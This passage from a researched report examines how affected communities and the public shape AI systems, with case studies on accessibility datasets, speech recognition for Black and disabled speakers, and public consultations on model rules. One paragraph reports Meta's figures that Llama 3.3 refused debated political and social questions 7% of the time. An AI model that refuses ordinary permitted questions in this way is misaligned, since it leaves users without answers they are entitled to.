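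Other measures applied more directly to AI. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee demanded large AI companies' communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether it had pushed them to censor their systems. Wired reported the same month that NIST had removed "AI fairness" from the work it expected of its AI safety partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In July Trump signed an order on "woke AI" requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order singled out DEI as a threat to accuracy and cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

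Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, developed a scale of ten skin tones that Google uses to make its image products work better for people with darker skin. He told the Associated Press in 2025 that he did not expect Google to abandon such work, because it wants customers in India and Africa, but that future projects could lose funding. His reasoning matches the staff interviews, where commercial arguments lasted longer than moral ones. Microsoft has kept fairness and inclusiveness among its principles.

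The clearest model change from this period went in the direction the new administration favoured. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on contested subjects. It reported that the new model refused to answer questions on debated political and social topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta chose the test, but it published figures for both the old and new models. The company reports from Microsoft and Google don't include comparable figures for harm to particular groups.

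In August 2025, Meta also made Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, an adviser on political bias in its AI. The role was part of a settlement of the lawsuit he brought after Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck is therefore an example of a person harmed by an AI system gaining access to its developer, but he needed a lawsuit to get it. It is not public whether his advice changed anything.

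It is harder to tell whether companies cut back their fairness testing, because a firm could rename the work, continue it quietly or stop it without much change in its public documents.

### Lost influence or dispersed work

Reports of team closures are similarly ambiguous. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still existed. Neither disputed that senior staff in existing teams now handled separate risks.

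Better evidence would follow the work from before a reorganisation to after it.

| What to compare | Sign of lost influence | Sign of dispersed work |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | They leave or take unrelated jobs | They keep enough time for the same work |
| Authority | Only the product team can delay its launch | Someone outside it still can, and sometimes does |
| Access | Reviewers first see a model shortly before release | Reviewers see training plans and early versions |
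| Recommendations | Developers adopt a smaller share | Developers adopt a similar or larger share |
| Results | Tests for harm stop, or scores get worse | Tests continue and scores hold up or improve |

The public record covers parts of this table. Twitter's ethics team clearly lost its staff. Internal documents obtained by NPR show that automated review at Meta moved authority to product teams. Google's staff feared losing access, but no public account describes what they can see now.

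Microsoft's case is more mixed. Its Sensitive Uses team still handles hundreds of cases a year, so formal review of high-risk products survived the loss of the ethics and society team. But the ethics and society team mainly helped designers at an earlier stage, and the number of reviews does not show whether anyone took over that work. None of these companies has published the share of recommendations that developers adopted before and after a reorganisation. A company that moved its reviewers one product group at a time could compare this share between groups whose reviewers had moved and those whose reviewers had not.

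The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is Twitter's creation of dedicated accessibility teams in September 2020. That June, it had launched voice tweets without captions, which excluded deaf users. Their complaints drew attention to the company's reliance on employees who volunteered for accessibility work on top of their normal jobs. After setting up the teams, Twitter added captions to voice tweets in July 2021 and made written descriptions of images easier to find in 2022.

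Disabled users' complaints led Twitter to create permanent jobs, and the improvements followed. Public pressure might have produced the captions without those jobs, and the changes were to features, not to a general model. To find out what users lost when Musk cut the jobs, researchers would need a similar record of faults and repairs from November 2022 onwards.

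## Case studies of projects and consultations with affected people

Accounts of individual projects show most closely how affected people work on AI systems. Young blind people helped Microsoft design a tool for finding lost belongings, Black Americans recorded 600 hours of speech for Howard University and Google, and OpenAI asked members of the public about the rules for its chatbot. The developers or their partners wrote most of these accounts and chose which projects to publish. A case study can therefore show that input made a difference in one project, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens.

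### ORBIT and Find My Things

Most image-recognition systems can identify general categories, such as keys or bags, but cannot tell one person's keys from another's. Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app that describes a blind user's surroundings aloud, had the same limit. According to Microsoft's *Shrinking the ‘data desert’*, too little suitable data existed to fix this, so City, University of London set up the ORBIT project, with a Microsoft grant, to build a public dataset from scratch.

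Blind and low-vision people in the UK filmed their own belongings on their phones for a benchmark dataset introduced in *ORBIT* (2021). Microsoft's *Where's my stuff* says the research team checked the recordings and removed any that could identify the person. By Microsoft's count, the dataset holds 3,822 videos of 486 objects by 77 people. Participants decided which belongings mattered to them, but the researchers set the two aims given in *ORBIT*: to advance research on learning from a few examples, and to make it possible for blind people to teach a recogniser about their own things.

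Microsoft's researchers then built such a recogniser, called Find My Things. *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* (Morrison, Grayson and colleagues, 2023) describes how they designed it with eight blind or low-vision people aged 14 to 25, whom they called citizen designers. The eight applied through VICTA, a British charity, and the team chose people who were already interested in design and engineering. The citizen designers attended three day-long workshops over four months. In the mornings they learned design methods and how computer vision works, and in the afternoons they tried different combinations of features in a working prototype.

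To teach the app an object, the user films it four times. The app picks 80 frames and passes each frame xᵢ through a neural network f, which turns the picture into a list of numbers. It then averages the lists:

p = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x₈₀)) / 80

The app stores the average as its record of the object. When the user searches for the object, the app divides the camera's view into boxes, compares each one with this record, and uses sound and vibration to guide the user towards a good match. The team trained the model on the ORBIT videos, so the 77 people's recordings directly shaped it.

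It mattered that blind people had done the filming. The system recognised objects in 90.5% of test frames on average when the team taught it only with flawless frames from the dataset, and in 97.0% when four-fifths of the teaching frames were both blurred and badly framed. People searching for their keys also produce blurred, badly framed pictures, so the flawed examples were closer to real use, and tidying up the footage would probably have made the tool worse.

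The citizen designers influenced how people teach the app.

| What the designers said or did | What the team built |
|---|---|
| They found constant instructions about where to point the camera stressful | The app gives a warning only when the object leaves the frame |
| One did not want a loud phone to attract attention in public | The app vibrates as well as making sounds |
| They found it tiring to think of different backgrounds for the videos | The app tells users to film on a table, a chair and the floor |
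| They preferred trying the app at once to receiving an accuracy score | The search screen opens as soon as the user has taught an object |

The last preference also affected the choice of model, because people can only test an object immediately if the app learns it within seconds. A larger network scored 74.8% on the ORBIT test, against 69.8% for the one the team chose, but it was much slower on a phone. The researchers made the final choice themselves, by holding up two phones with different models and searching for the same object. Still, participants' wishes probably helped to decide which model went into the product, which is rare.

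Fifteen people, three of them citizen designers, then tried the app at home. They said it had helped at least somewhat in 71 of the 86 searches without a technical fault (83%). Another 30 searches had faults, such as a covered camera, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 61%. The participants taught the app 58 objects, including a braille stylus, a pair of pliers and two guide dogs, which supports the decision to let people choose their own objects.

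By October 2024 the feature was publicly available in Seeing AI, according to Microsoft's *Find My Things*. Microsoft controls the app, but the ORBIT data are public. Morrison and colleagues do not mention paying the citizen designers, though they hoped the training would lead some of them into technology careers. The dataset and basic technique already existed when the eight joined, so they shaped a tool for finding objects but had less chance to say that blind people needed something else more.

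### Be My Eyes, OpenAI and Microsoft

Be My Eyes connects blind people by live video with sighted volunteers, who help with tasks such as reading a recipe. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which sends a user's photograph to OpenAI's GPT-4 and returns a description. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August, and by September it had 16,000 testers. OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022, so the testers could influence its later adjustment and release but not its original training data.

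The testers reported that the model made basic errors, sometimes with great confidence. One said it had described an item that wasn't on the menu. OpenAI wrote that such errors became rarer and less severe during the test, but gave no rates. The testers' reports may not have caused the improvement, since OpenAI was already working on the model's accuracy.

In September 2023, Be My Eyes told users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. Testers objected because they wanted to check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs. Be My Eyes stressed that it was asking for descriptions, not the names of strangers. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was designing safeguards to let the Be My Eyes product describe people's faces without naming them.

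Be My Eyes (2024) later quoted its vice-chair, Bryan Bashin, who is blind, as saying that 19,000 testers had "convinced OpenAI" to allow fuller descriptions. Both companies say that OpenAI first restricted the descriptions, was asked to allow more, and then loosened the restriction. Their agreement is unusually good evidence that affected people changed what a general-purpose model was allowed to do.

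Bashin went further and said that blind people had bent the model "to their needs". OpenAI's document supports a narrower claim, because it describes an arrangement for one product, and OpenAI kept its general refusal to identify people. The companies are also business partners, and Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were the first backers of a non-profit that Be My Eyes created to keep its tools free, so none of them is a neutral judge of the partnership.

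Be My Eyes also supplies training data. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) announced that the app would provide videos showing the objects, lighting and camera angles typical of blind people's lives. Microsoft planned to use them to make its scene descriptions more accurate. Be My Eyes has since confirmed that it provided videos for training. Training data reaches a model more directly than input from a workshop, but showing what the videos contributed would require a public comparison of Microsoft's models with and without them.

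The videos come from calls between blind users and volunteers. Photographs sent to Be My AI, and the descriptions it returns, are excluded from training, apart from tests for which users give separate permission. The earlier rule was less clear. In May 2024, *Be My Eyes and privacy* (blindpk, 2024), a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, pointed out that the company's privacy policy and its FAQ contradicted each other on whether an outside AI provider could train on such pictures. Be My Eyes tightened the policy two months later, but did not say that this complaint was the reason.

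Be My Eyes uses an opt-out system for consent to the videos. The day before the public announcement, it emailed users *An Important Message for All Users of the Be My Eyes App* (Wiberg, 2024), which included a personal link for opting out. Opting out covers past and future videos, and users who do so keep full access to the app. This gives users a real choice, but anyone who never opened the email is included by default. An opt-in system would have produced fewer videos but much better evidence that people agreed.

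The protection of personal details is also limited. Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026) requires recipients to keep the videos confidential, use them only for research and development, and destroy them afterwards, though destroying a video does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The company removes identifying data attached to each file, but warns that it cannot guarantee to remove "all, or even most," of the personal information within a video. It advises users not to show their post or discuss their medicines. But people call volunteers to have things read to them, and someone who needs to tell pill bottles apart can hardly follow that advice.

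Be My Eyes says that it may receive payment for the videos and that the law may treat this as a sale of personal data. Its policy does not promise users a share. In February 2026 the company also agreed to provide videos to Meta. Be My Eyes (2026) expects the data to improve Meta's AI glasses for blind people and to help Meta's models with "a number of general tasks". Blind users may therefore be contributing to products for everyone, which strengthens the case for paying them.

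Blind board members have more control over these deals than ordinary users do. Be My Eyes says the blind members of its board have ultimate authority over decisions about AI training and could have vetoed the policy. Ordinary users can only withdraw their own videos.

### Project Elevate Black Voices

Speech recognition often works less well for Black Americans. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which the error rate was higher for Black speakers than for white speakers by 22 percentage points with Apple's system, 15 with Amazon's and 12 with Google's. Lucretia Williams, the Howard researcher who led the project, has noticed that articles quoting her sometimes drop the "-ed" from a word, which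 she blames on transcription software.

A company cannot fix this simply by using more recordings from its existing customers. Heldreth (2023) explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that many Black users change the way they speak so that a device will understand them. Google's own data therefore contain little natural African American English, and a system trained on those recordings would keep learning the speech that people use with machines.

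In 2023, Google and Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, announced a joint project to record people speaking naturally. The team held events in several cities with Black panellists, where people could ask awkward questions about privacy before deciding whether to sign up. More than 530 African Americans from 32 states answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" over three weeks and earned up to $599 each. A Black-owned company transcribed the 600 hours of recordings.

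The project explicitly divides control between Google and Howard University. Google funded it, provided the recording infrastructure and received a licence to use the data commercially. Howard recruited the speakers, owns the dataset and decides who else may have it. At first, Howard offered the dataset only to researchers and institutions within historically Black colleges and universities, and planned to consider other applicants later.

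Howard's ownership gives a Black institution lasting control over recordings that a technology firm would normally keep. The Māori speakers who refused to give corporations their recordings still kept more control, because Google had a licence to the Howard recordings from the start. Howard also exercises its control on the speakers' behalf, so a participant who disliked a future licence would presumably have to persuade the university to refuse it.

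Restricting access to the recordings protects the speakers from misuse, but it also means that Google could use the recordings before Apple or Amazon, whose systems had larger gaps in the 2020 study. Black iPhone users won't benefit from the project until Howard widens access or Apple collects its own data.

Few speech projects share this much control. The 2025 review *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* found that community consent and participation in governance remained underdeveloped. Few of the studies it covered asked the community to check a system after training.

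At the release, Howard said that Google could use the recordings to improve its products, and Washingtonian reported that Google would do so. Neither gave a word error rate for Google's system before and after training on the recordings. The documented results are therefore a dataset and a licence. Google's speech recognition has probably improved or will improve, but this has not been shown. Google could publish the two error rates without releasing any recordings, by training on some of the speakers and testing both versions of the system on the others.

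### Project Gecko and Samiksha

Microsoft's Project Gecko builds AI tools for people whose languages and working lives are poorly represented in ordinary training data. It began with small farms in Kenya and India. Microsoft's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority* explains that the researchers chose agriculture because progress there can also improve health, education and resilience to climate change. This is a sensible reason, but Microsoft chose the subject before farmers joined the project.

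Microsoft's Project Gecko works through Digital Green, a development organisation whose FarmerChat assistant already served farmers. *Project Gecko* describes a plan to "co-create AI experiences with local users", beginning with close observation of how people live and work. In one prototype, an AI agent searches videos made within farming communities, so an answer about a crop can come from someone who grows it nearby. A farmer in Nyeri County can ask a question aloud in Kikuyu and get a reply in text, sound and video, according to HapaKenya's *Microsoft launches AI to empower farmers with speech models* (2025).

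The team built its speech tools from scratch for Swahili, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Dholuo, Maa and Somali, using 3,000 hours of crowd-sourced Kenyan speech. It also used small language models that run on cheap phones. Because the models are new, the speakers helped shape the models themselves, not just the interface. Morrison and colleagues trace particular design decisions to their citizen designers, but it is harder to trace one to a farmer in this project.

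Pay for this work can be low by the standards of the companies that benefit. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a paper on a dataset of Kenyan languages, reports that speakers earned 2,000 shillings, about $16, for each hour of recordings that passed checks. Transcribers earned about $38 an hour. The project set all its rates above Kenya's minimum wage. Participants in the Howard project could receive up to $599 each, and the finished dataset contains a little over an hour of speech per person. The comparison is rough because living costs and the tasks differed, but recorded speech evidently costs companies much less in Kenya than in Washington.

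Some of Gecko's results are open to others. Total Telecom's *Microsoft launches Project Gecko to produce AI systems in low resourced languages* reports that Microsoft published the system's code. Microsoft says that co-design in East Africa, South Asia and elsewhere helped inform PazaBench, a public ranking of speech recognition that initially covered 39 African languages. The ranking could affect many companies' models if those companies compete to do well on it. Kikuyu speakers could also use it to check whether the next version of a system had improved.

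Samiksha, Microsoft's evaluation project in India, involves people at the testing stage. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes how civil-society organisations and users help to identify what people need, choose what to test and decide how to score the answers. The first version covers healthcare chatbots. If a user asks about a child's fever, for example, a doctor writing a test might check only whether the advice is medically correct, while a local health group might also ask whether the family could follow it, for instance if the nearest clinic is a day's journey away.

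People who decide how to score answers have real power, because they determine what counts as a good chatbot, but the scoring does not oblige anyone to improve a chatbot that scores badly. That would require something like Bachmann and colleagues' binding thresholds.

### Asking the public about general rules

The previous cases involved people with a particular disability, language or occupation. Some companies have instead consulted the wider public about how AI should behave.

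In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise it called collective alignment, in which it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to contentious questions. It then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The preferences mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI considered amending it and adopted some of the changes.

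OpenAI also explained what it had not adopted. It declined to allow political content tailored to individuals because this could help campaigns target people on a large scale. It postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which it supported in principle but thought needed more research and product work. Companies rarely publish their refusals. Doing so makes the exercise easier to judge, because participants can see that OpenAI considered the idea and critics can argue with its reasons.

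A change in written behaviour rules counts here as a model change, but an amendment has no effect until OpenAI trains or instructs a model to follow it. Many amendments also clarify what a model already does. The clearest check would be to ask the model the disputed questions many times before and after the amendment, and have the original participants judge the answers. OpenAI controlled the questions and decided which disagreements to act on, so this was a consultation, though its result was more visible than most.

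Meta's community forums gave people more time to think by using deliberative polling, a method developed at Stanford. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, survey it, and send everyone balanced briefing material. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups and question experts before answering the same survey again. The change in their answers shows how discussion affected their opinions.

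Meta's first large forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab was about bullying in virtual reality and drew about 6,000 people from 32 countries. Another forum, in 2023, gathered 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. Majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could use people's past conversations to improve its answers, as long as it told them.

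Meta later gave its assistant a memory, which fits that recommendation, but it had strong commercial reasons to do so and competitors were adding the same feature. There is much better evidence of a forum's influence when a company follows a recommendation it did not already want. For example, a company might turn chatbot memory off by default because a majority asked for it, even though the feature would then be used less.

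The later Industry-Wide Forum, a Stanford discussion of AI agents, brought together several companies, including Microsoft and Meta. A joint forum costs each company less and makes it harder for any one of them to choose flattering questions, but it also makes responsibility vaguer, since each company can wait for the others to act first. Microsoft's report describes the discussion but doesn't name a product decision that followed.

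These forums rank as "including", one level above OpenAI's exercise, but more deliberation did not bring more visible influence. OpenAI's exercise was closer to a survey, yet it produced a list of amendments and refusals. This may be because the companies asked about different things. OpenAI could compare the answers with an existing rulebook, while a product team given a broad recommendation to be transparent has to decide what that means.

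### Does participation scale?

Suresh and colleagues' argument about general-purpose models explains some of this pattern. Whether an AI system causes harm depends heavily on where people use it. For example, a word missing from a transcript may be a nuisance in a message to a friend but dangerous in a medical record. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot ask people about every setting, so both its questions and their answers are abstract.

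In a random sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 0.5% of the population would have about five members, so their needs would barely affect the average, even if an AI model failed them badly. OpenAI learned much more about describing faces from 16,000 blind testers than it could have from a general survey.

Suresh and colleagues propose two narrower settings, layered above the general model, which they call the foundation. In the middle layer, the "subfloor", people concerned with one field, such as clinical care or journalism, develop shared data, tests and rules. In the top layer, the "surface", the people affected by a single application shape how it works. The subfloor is meant to save effort, since many applications can share what it produces.

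Eight people were enough to improve Find My Things because they were discussing one task. Samiksha, a test of healthcare chatbots, could serve many developers. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* argues that its method can transfer to other subjects and countries, given suitable local partners. The procedure is easy to copy, but most of the work has to be repeated because each new test needs people who know the place and the subject.

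The Be My Eyes case shows a weakness in the plan, because an application can offer only what its underlying model permits. The company had close contact with its users and wanted the app to describe faces, but the app could not do so while OpenAI's system withheld the descriptions. Similarly, a hospital in Nairobi could hold excellent consultations about an interface and still have to use a speech recogniser trained on very little Kikuyu.

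Local participation therefore needs a way to affect the foundation model. Be My Eyes had one because OpenAI wanted it as an early partner and it could speak for thousands of testers. A small charity that bought the same model through a website would have much less influence. A developer could offer a more dependable route by accepting test results from recognised groups, replying to each within a fixed time, and publishing what it changed. The developer would still make the final decision, but people would notice if it ignored the groups.

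Companies can also use data from a specific community to train a general model, as with the Be My Eyes videos. This scales well for the company because one agreement covers thousands of people. But those people don't gain power as the scale increases, and the larger and more general the model becomes, the harder it is for them to know how their recordings are used. The argument about scale is therefore stronger for shared decisions than for contributed data.

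### Who could decide what

The levels below are judgements, since a project can give different people different powers. "Change" refers to changes that the accounts document and excludes promised improvements.

| Project | Where input landed | Who controls the result | Documented change | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | Training data | The dataset is public | A recogniser trained on blind people's videos | Consulting |
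| Find My Things | Interface, with some effect on the choice of model | Microsoft | Warnings, vibration, filming method and immediate testing | Collaborating |
| Be My AI test | Evaluation and release | OpenAI and Be My Eyes | OpenAI moved to allow descriptions of faces in this product | Consulting |
| Be My Eyes videos | Training data | Recipients, within the limits of their agreements | Microsoft received videos for training | Consulting for users, owning for blind board members |
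| Elevate Black Voices | Training data | Howard, with a commercial licence for Google | A 600-hour dataset | Consulting for speakers, owning for Howard |
| Project Gecko | Training data and design | Microsoft and its partners, with some code public | Speech tools for six languages | Collaborating, by Microsoft's account |
| Samiksha | Evaluation | The project's researchers and partners | A healthcare test that reflects local needs | Collaborating |
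| Collective alignment | Written behaviour rules | OpenAI | Some amendments to the Model Spec | Consulting |
| Meta's forums and the Industry-Wide Forum | General recommendations | The companies | None clearly traceable to the forums | Including |

The table probably makes the industry look better than it is, because a company has little reason to write up a consultation it ignored or a project that participants persuaded it to abandon. The employee who told Groves and colleagues about being sent back for "a different answer" described work that would never appear as a case study. Companies could correct for this by announcing each consultation before it starts and later reporting the result, much as medical researchers register trials, so that outsiders could count the consultations that changed nothing.

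## Experiments on whether community data and public input change a model

Unlike most case studies, an experiment can compare two versions of a model on the same test, one with a community's contribution and one without. The versions must otherwise be identical, because if one also has a newer design, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the contribution. Speech recognition tests also need new speakers, because a model may do well only on voices it was trained on.

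Researchers have tested whether recordings of disabled people's speech, and rules that members of the public wrote for a chatbot, change how models behave. The recordings cut errors by about a third in the best-controlled tests, while the rules had a smaller effect.

### Counting errors

The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who asks "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", with one wrong word out of five, or 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", with one wrong word and one missing word, or 40%. A voice assistant could probably still answer the question from the second transcript, despite its higher error rate.

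If a recogniser makes 20 errors in every 100 words and retraining cuts this to 12, the absolute improvement is 8 percentage points and the relative improvement is 8/20, or 40%. A fall from 50% to 30% is also a 40% relative improvement, but it leaves almost one word in three wrong. A company that announces only the relative figure doesn't tell users how many errors remain, which is what they most need to know.

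### The Speech Accessibility Project

The University of Illinois runs the Speech Accessibility Project with funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It collects recordings from people whose disabilities affect their speech and shares them with companies and researchers. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that until 2023, the largest public English collection of such speech suitable for experiments held 22 hours of recordings from 16 people. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest published error rates for speech recognition fell by a factor of three for people with dysarthria (speech that is hard to understand because of weak or poorly controlled muscles) and by a factor of five for everyone else.

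The project started with Parkinson's disease in 2023 and later added cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke and ALS. Speech specialists screened the volunteers and turned away 463 of the first 746 people with Parkinson's because their speech was within the normal range. They asked the others to use their "at-home voice", since people tend to speak more clearly to a computer. Google had found that Black users also changed how they spoke to computers.

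The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that many potential participants had not heard of it or did not trust it, and that some had had bad experiences with research. It therefore worked with nearly 15 organisations that already served the people it hoped to recruit. They put 4,500 people in touch with the project, and nearly 2,000 enrolled. The organisations also helped to adapt the recording software and the prompts. For example, people with Down syndrome might explain how to send a text message, and people with Parkinson's how to post a letter.

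The Speech Accessibility Project pays participants $180 in Amazon gift codes for 600 recordings, and a caregiver who helps can receive up to $90, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Residents of Texas, Washington and Illinois, the home state of the university that runs the project, cannot take part because of state privacy laws. In 2026 the project began recruiting deaf and hard-of-hearing people with Gallaudet University, and people who stutter with the non-profit AImpower.org. AImpower.org describes its main role as "an advocate for the stuttering community" (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026).

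In the first test, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues compared two copies of the same speech model. The model's developers had tuned one on 960 hours of audiobooks, and the researchers tuned the other on 151 hours of speech from people with Parkinson's. They tested both on speech from 42 other people with the disease.

| Test material | Error rate after audiobooks | Error rate after project recordings |
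|---|---|---|
| Everything not in the project's training texts | 36.3% | 23.7% |
| Spontaneous answers only | 37.0% | 23.1% |
| Sentences from novels, including some from the training texts | 25.4% | 19.6% |

The version trained on the project's recordings made 35% fewer errors on new material than the version trained on audiobooks, although there were far fewer hours of project recordings. But the recordings also differed in content. The project's participants read many commands for digital assistants, such as requests to set a reminder, which rarely occur in audiobooks. The improvement was smaller on sentences from novels, which were more familiar to the audiobook version, so some of the overall gain probably came from learning what people say to assistants. A better control would use the same prompts, read at home by people without speech disabilities.

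Error rates also varied widely between people. Even after the tuning, the model got 67% of one speaker's words wrong and 93% of another's, so neither could use it for dictation. A company that published only the average would not reveal this.

### The 2025 competition and what followed

Zheng and colleagues describe a competition that used a later release with about 415 hours of speech from 524 people, covering all five conditions. The baseline, OpenAI's speech model Whisper large-v2 with no extra training, had an error rate of 17.8% on people whose recordings the organisers had held back. A team from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan won with an error rate of 8.1%, 54% lower than the baseline.

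The recordings explain only part of the winners' improvement, because the winners also started from a different model, Nvidia's Parakeet, cut long recordings into sentences and averaged several versions of their model. The third-placed team is a closer comparison because it tuned the same Whisper model as the baseline. It reached 10.5%, though it also used software to remove words that the model had invented. Ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the baseline, so even a team with good data can produce a worse recogniser.

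The five best systems averaged 10.1% for people with Parkinson's and 7.4% for people with ALS, compared with about 17% for both groups at the baseline. The organisers had too few test speakers with the other three conditions to give reliable results. A similar release had the same imbalance. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025) reports that about 74% of the recordings in that release came from people with Parkinson's, 4% from people with Down syndrome and 2% from people who had had a stroke.

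The second competition, which the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted for 2026, should help to correct this because its data are more balanced across the conditions. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) will also reward systems that transcribe speech quickly enough for live uses such as ordering food by voice.

Another approach is to give a model a description of someone's speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested this on project data from 959 speakers, giving models clinical details such as whether a speaker's voice was breathy. After fine-tuning, one model did equally well with correct and incorrect details, and another improved slightly with the correct ones in two set-ups, so for now such descriptions look like a poor substitute for recordings.

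All five funders have committed to using the data to improve their products, but Microsoft is the only one whose results appear on the project's home page. In January 2025 the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) announced that Microsoft was adding the resulting improvements to its Azure speech service, which other companies build into their own products. Microsoft measured accuracy gains of 18% to 60% over the model then used in the service, depending on the speaker's disability. It also ran its usual tests on typical speech to check that performance had not worsened.

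Microsoft reported a before-and-after comparison for a model change in a commercial product, which is more than Google or Howard University has published about the Elevate Black Voices recordings. But it did not publish the underlying error rates or explain how it calculated the percentages. If they are relative cuts in errors, a recogniser that got 30% of words wrong would now get between 12% and about 25% wrong. At the upper end, a user would still have to correct about one word in four.

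### Project Euphonia and typical speech

Google researchers tested whether training a main speech recogniser on unusual speech makes it worse for most customers, which might make a company hesitate to do so. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added about 1,000 hours of recordings from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of speech from people with speech disorders, to roughly 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech. They kept the rest of the data and the starting model the same, and no speaker or phrase appeared in both training and testing.

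| Test speakers | Error rate without Euphonia | Error rate with Euphonia | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild speech disorder | 10.7% | 7.3% | 32% |
| Moderate speech disorder | 29.5% | 19.6% | 34% |
| Severe speech disorder | 48.1% | 31.3% | 35% |
| Typical speech, US English | 13.5% | 13.5% | None |
| Typical speech, 18 other languages | 19.4% | 19.4% | None |

This comparison is stronger evidence than the competition because the community's recordings were the main difference between the versions. The recordings made up about 1% of the data, and errors fell by about a third at every level of severity, with no measurable loss of accuracy for typical speakers. The improvement was smaller, at 26%, when 29 people with speech disorders spoke spontaneously instead of repeating phrases. Real conversation is harder to transcribe, so 26% is probably closer to the improvement users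 would notice.

The table shows results for the best of five weightings of the Euphonia recordings in training. At the heaviest weighting, the error rate for people with mild disorders rose to 15.1%, higher than with no Euphonia data, and recognition of typical speech also got slightly worse. A company therefore has to test how much weight to give the recordings. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for Gemma, a small Google language model trained to transcribe speech. A mix of 30% Euphonia and 70% audiobook data worked well on disordered speech with little loss on typical speech, while training on either source alone gave very poor results on the other kind of speech.

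Tobin and colleagues also compared the general model with personalised ones, each tuned on one user's recordings. On a shared set of test phrases, the general model's error rate fell from 28.8% to 17.5% with the Euphonia data, but the personalised models reached 11.3%. The general model works immediately, whereas a personalised one requires the user to record hundreds of phrases, which may exhaust someone with ALS. People with severe disorders may still need a personalised model, since the general one got nearly a third of their words wrong.

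The study tested a research model, so it shows what Google could do but not what its customers received. Other companies cannot use the recordings because Euphonia's participants did not consent to public sharing. The Illinois project's consent form allows sharing, including for commercial use, so more disabled people can benefit, but the speakers have less control over who uses their voices.

### A constitution written by the public

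In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations on AI, ran a similar experiment using the public's opinions, called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that its employees had selected. The experiment tested what would happen if members of the public wrote the list instead.

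In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race, and they excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.

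The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not meet, which left 275 statements. The researchers then used the voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups, and multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing).

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That would have missed the cut-off of 0.723, which the researchers chose so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. The formula stops a larger group from outvoting a smaller one, but it leaves out the questions that divide people most. For example, statements that put the common good before individual rights missed the cut-off, and so did those that put individual liberty first.

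About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. One of its principles favoured answers that are "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". It had broad support, even though the organisers had not selected participants for disability.

To train a model on such principles, the developer collects pairs of answers to many prompts. Another model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and the training rewards answers like it. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time, and were trained the same way except for the constitution.

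| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

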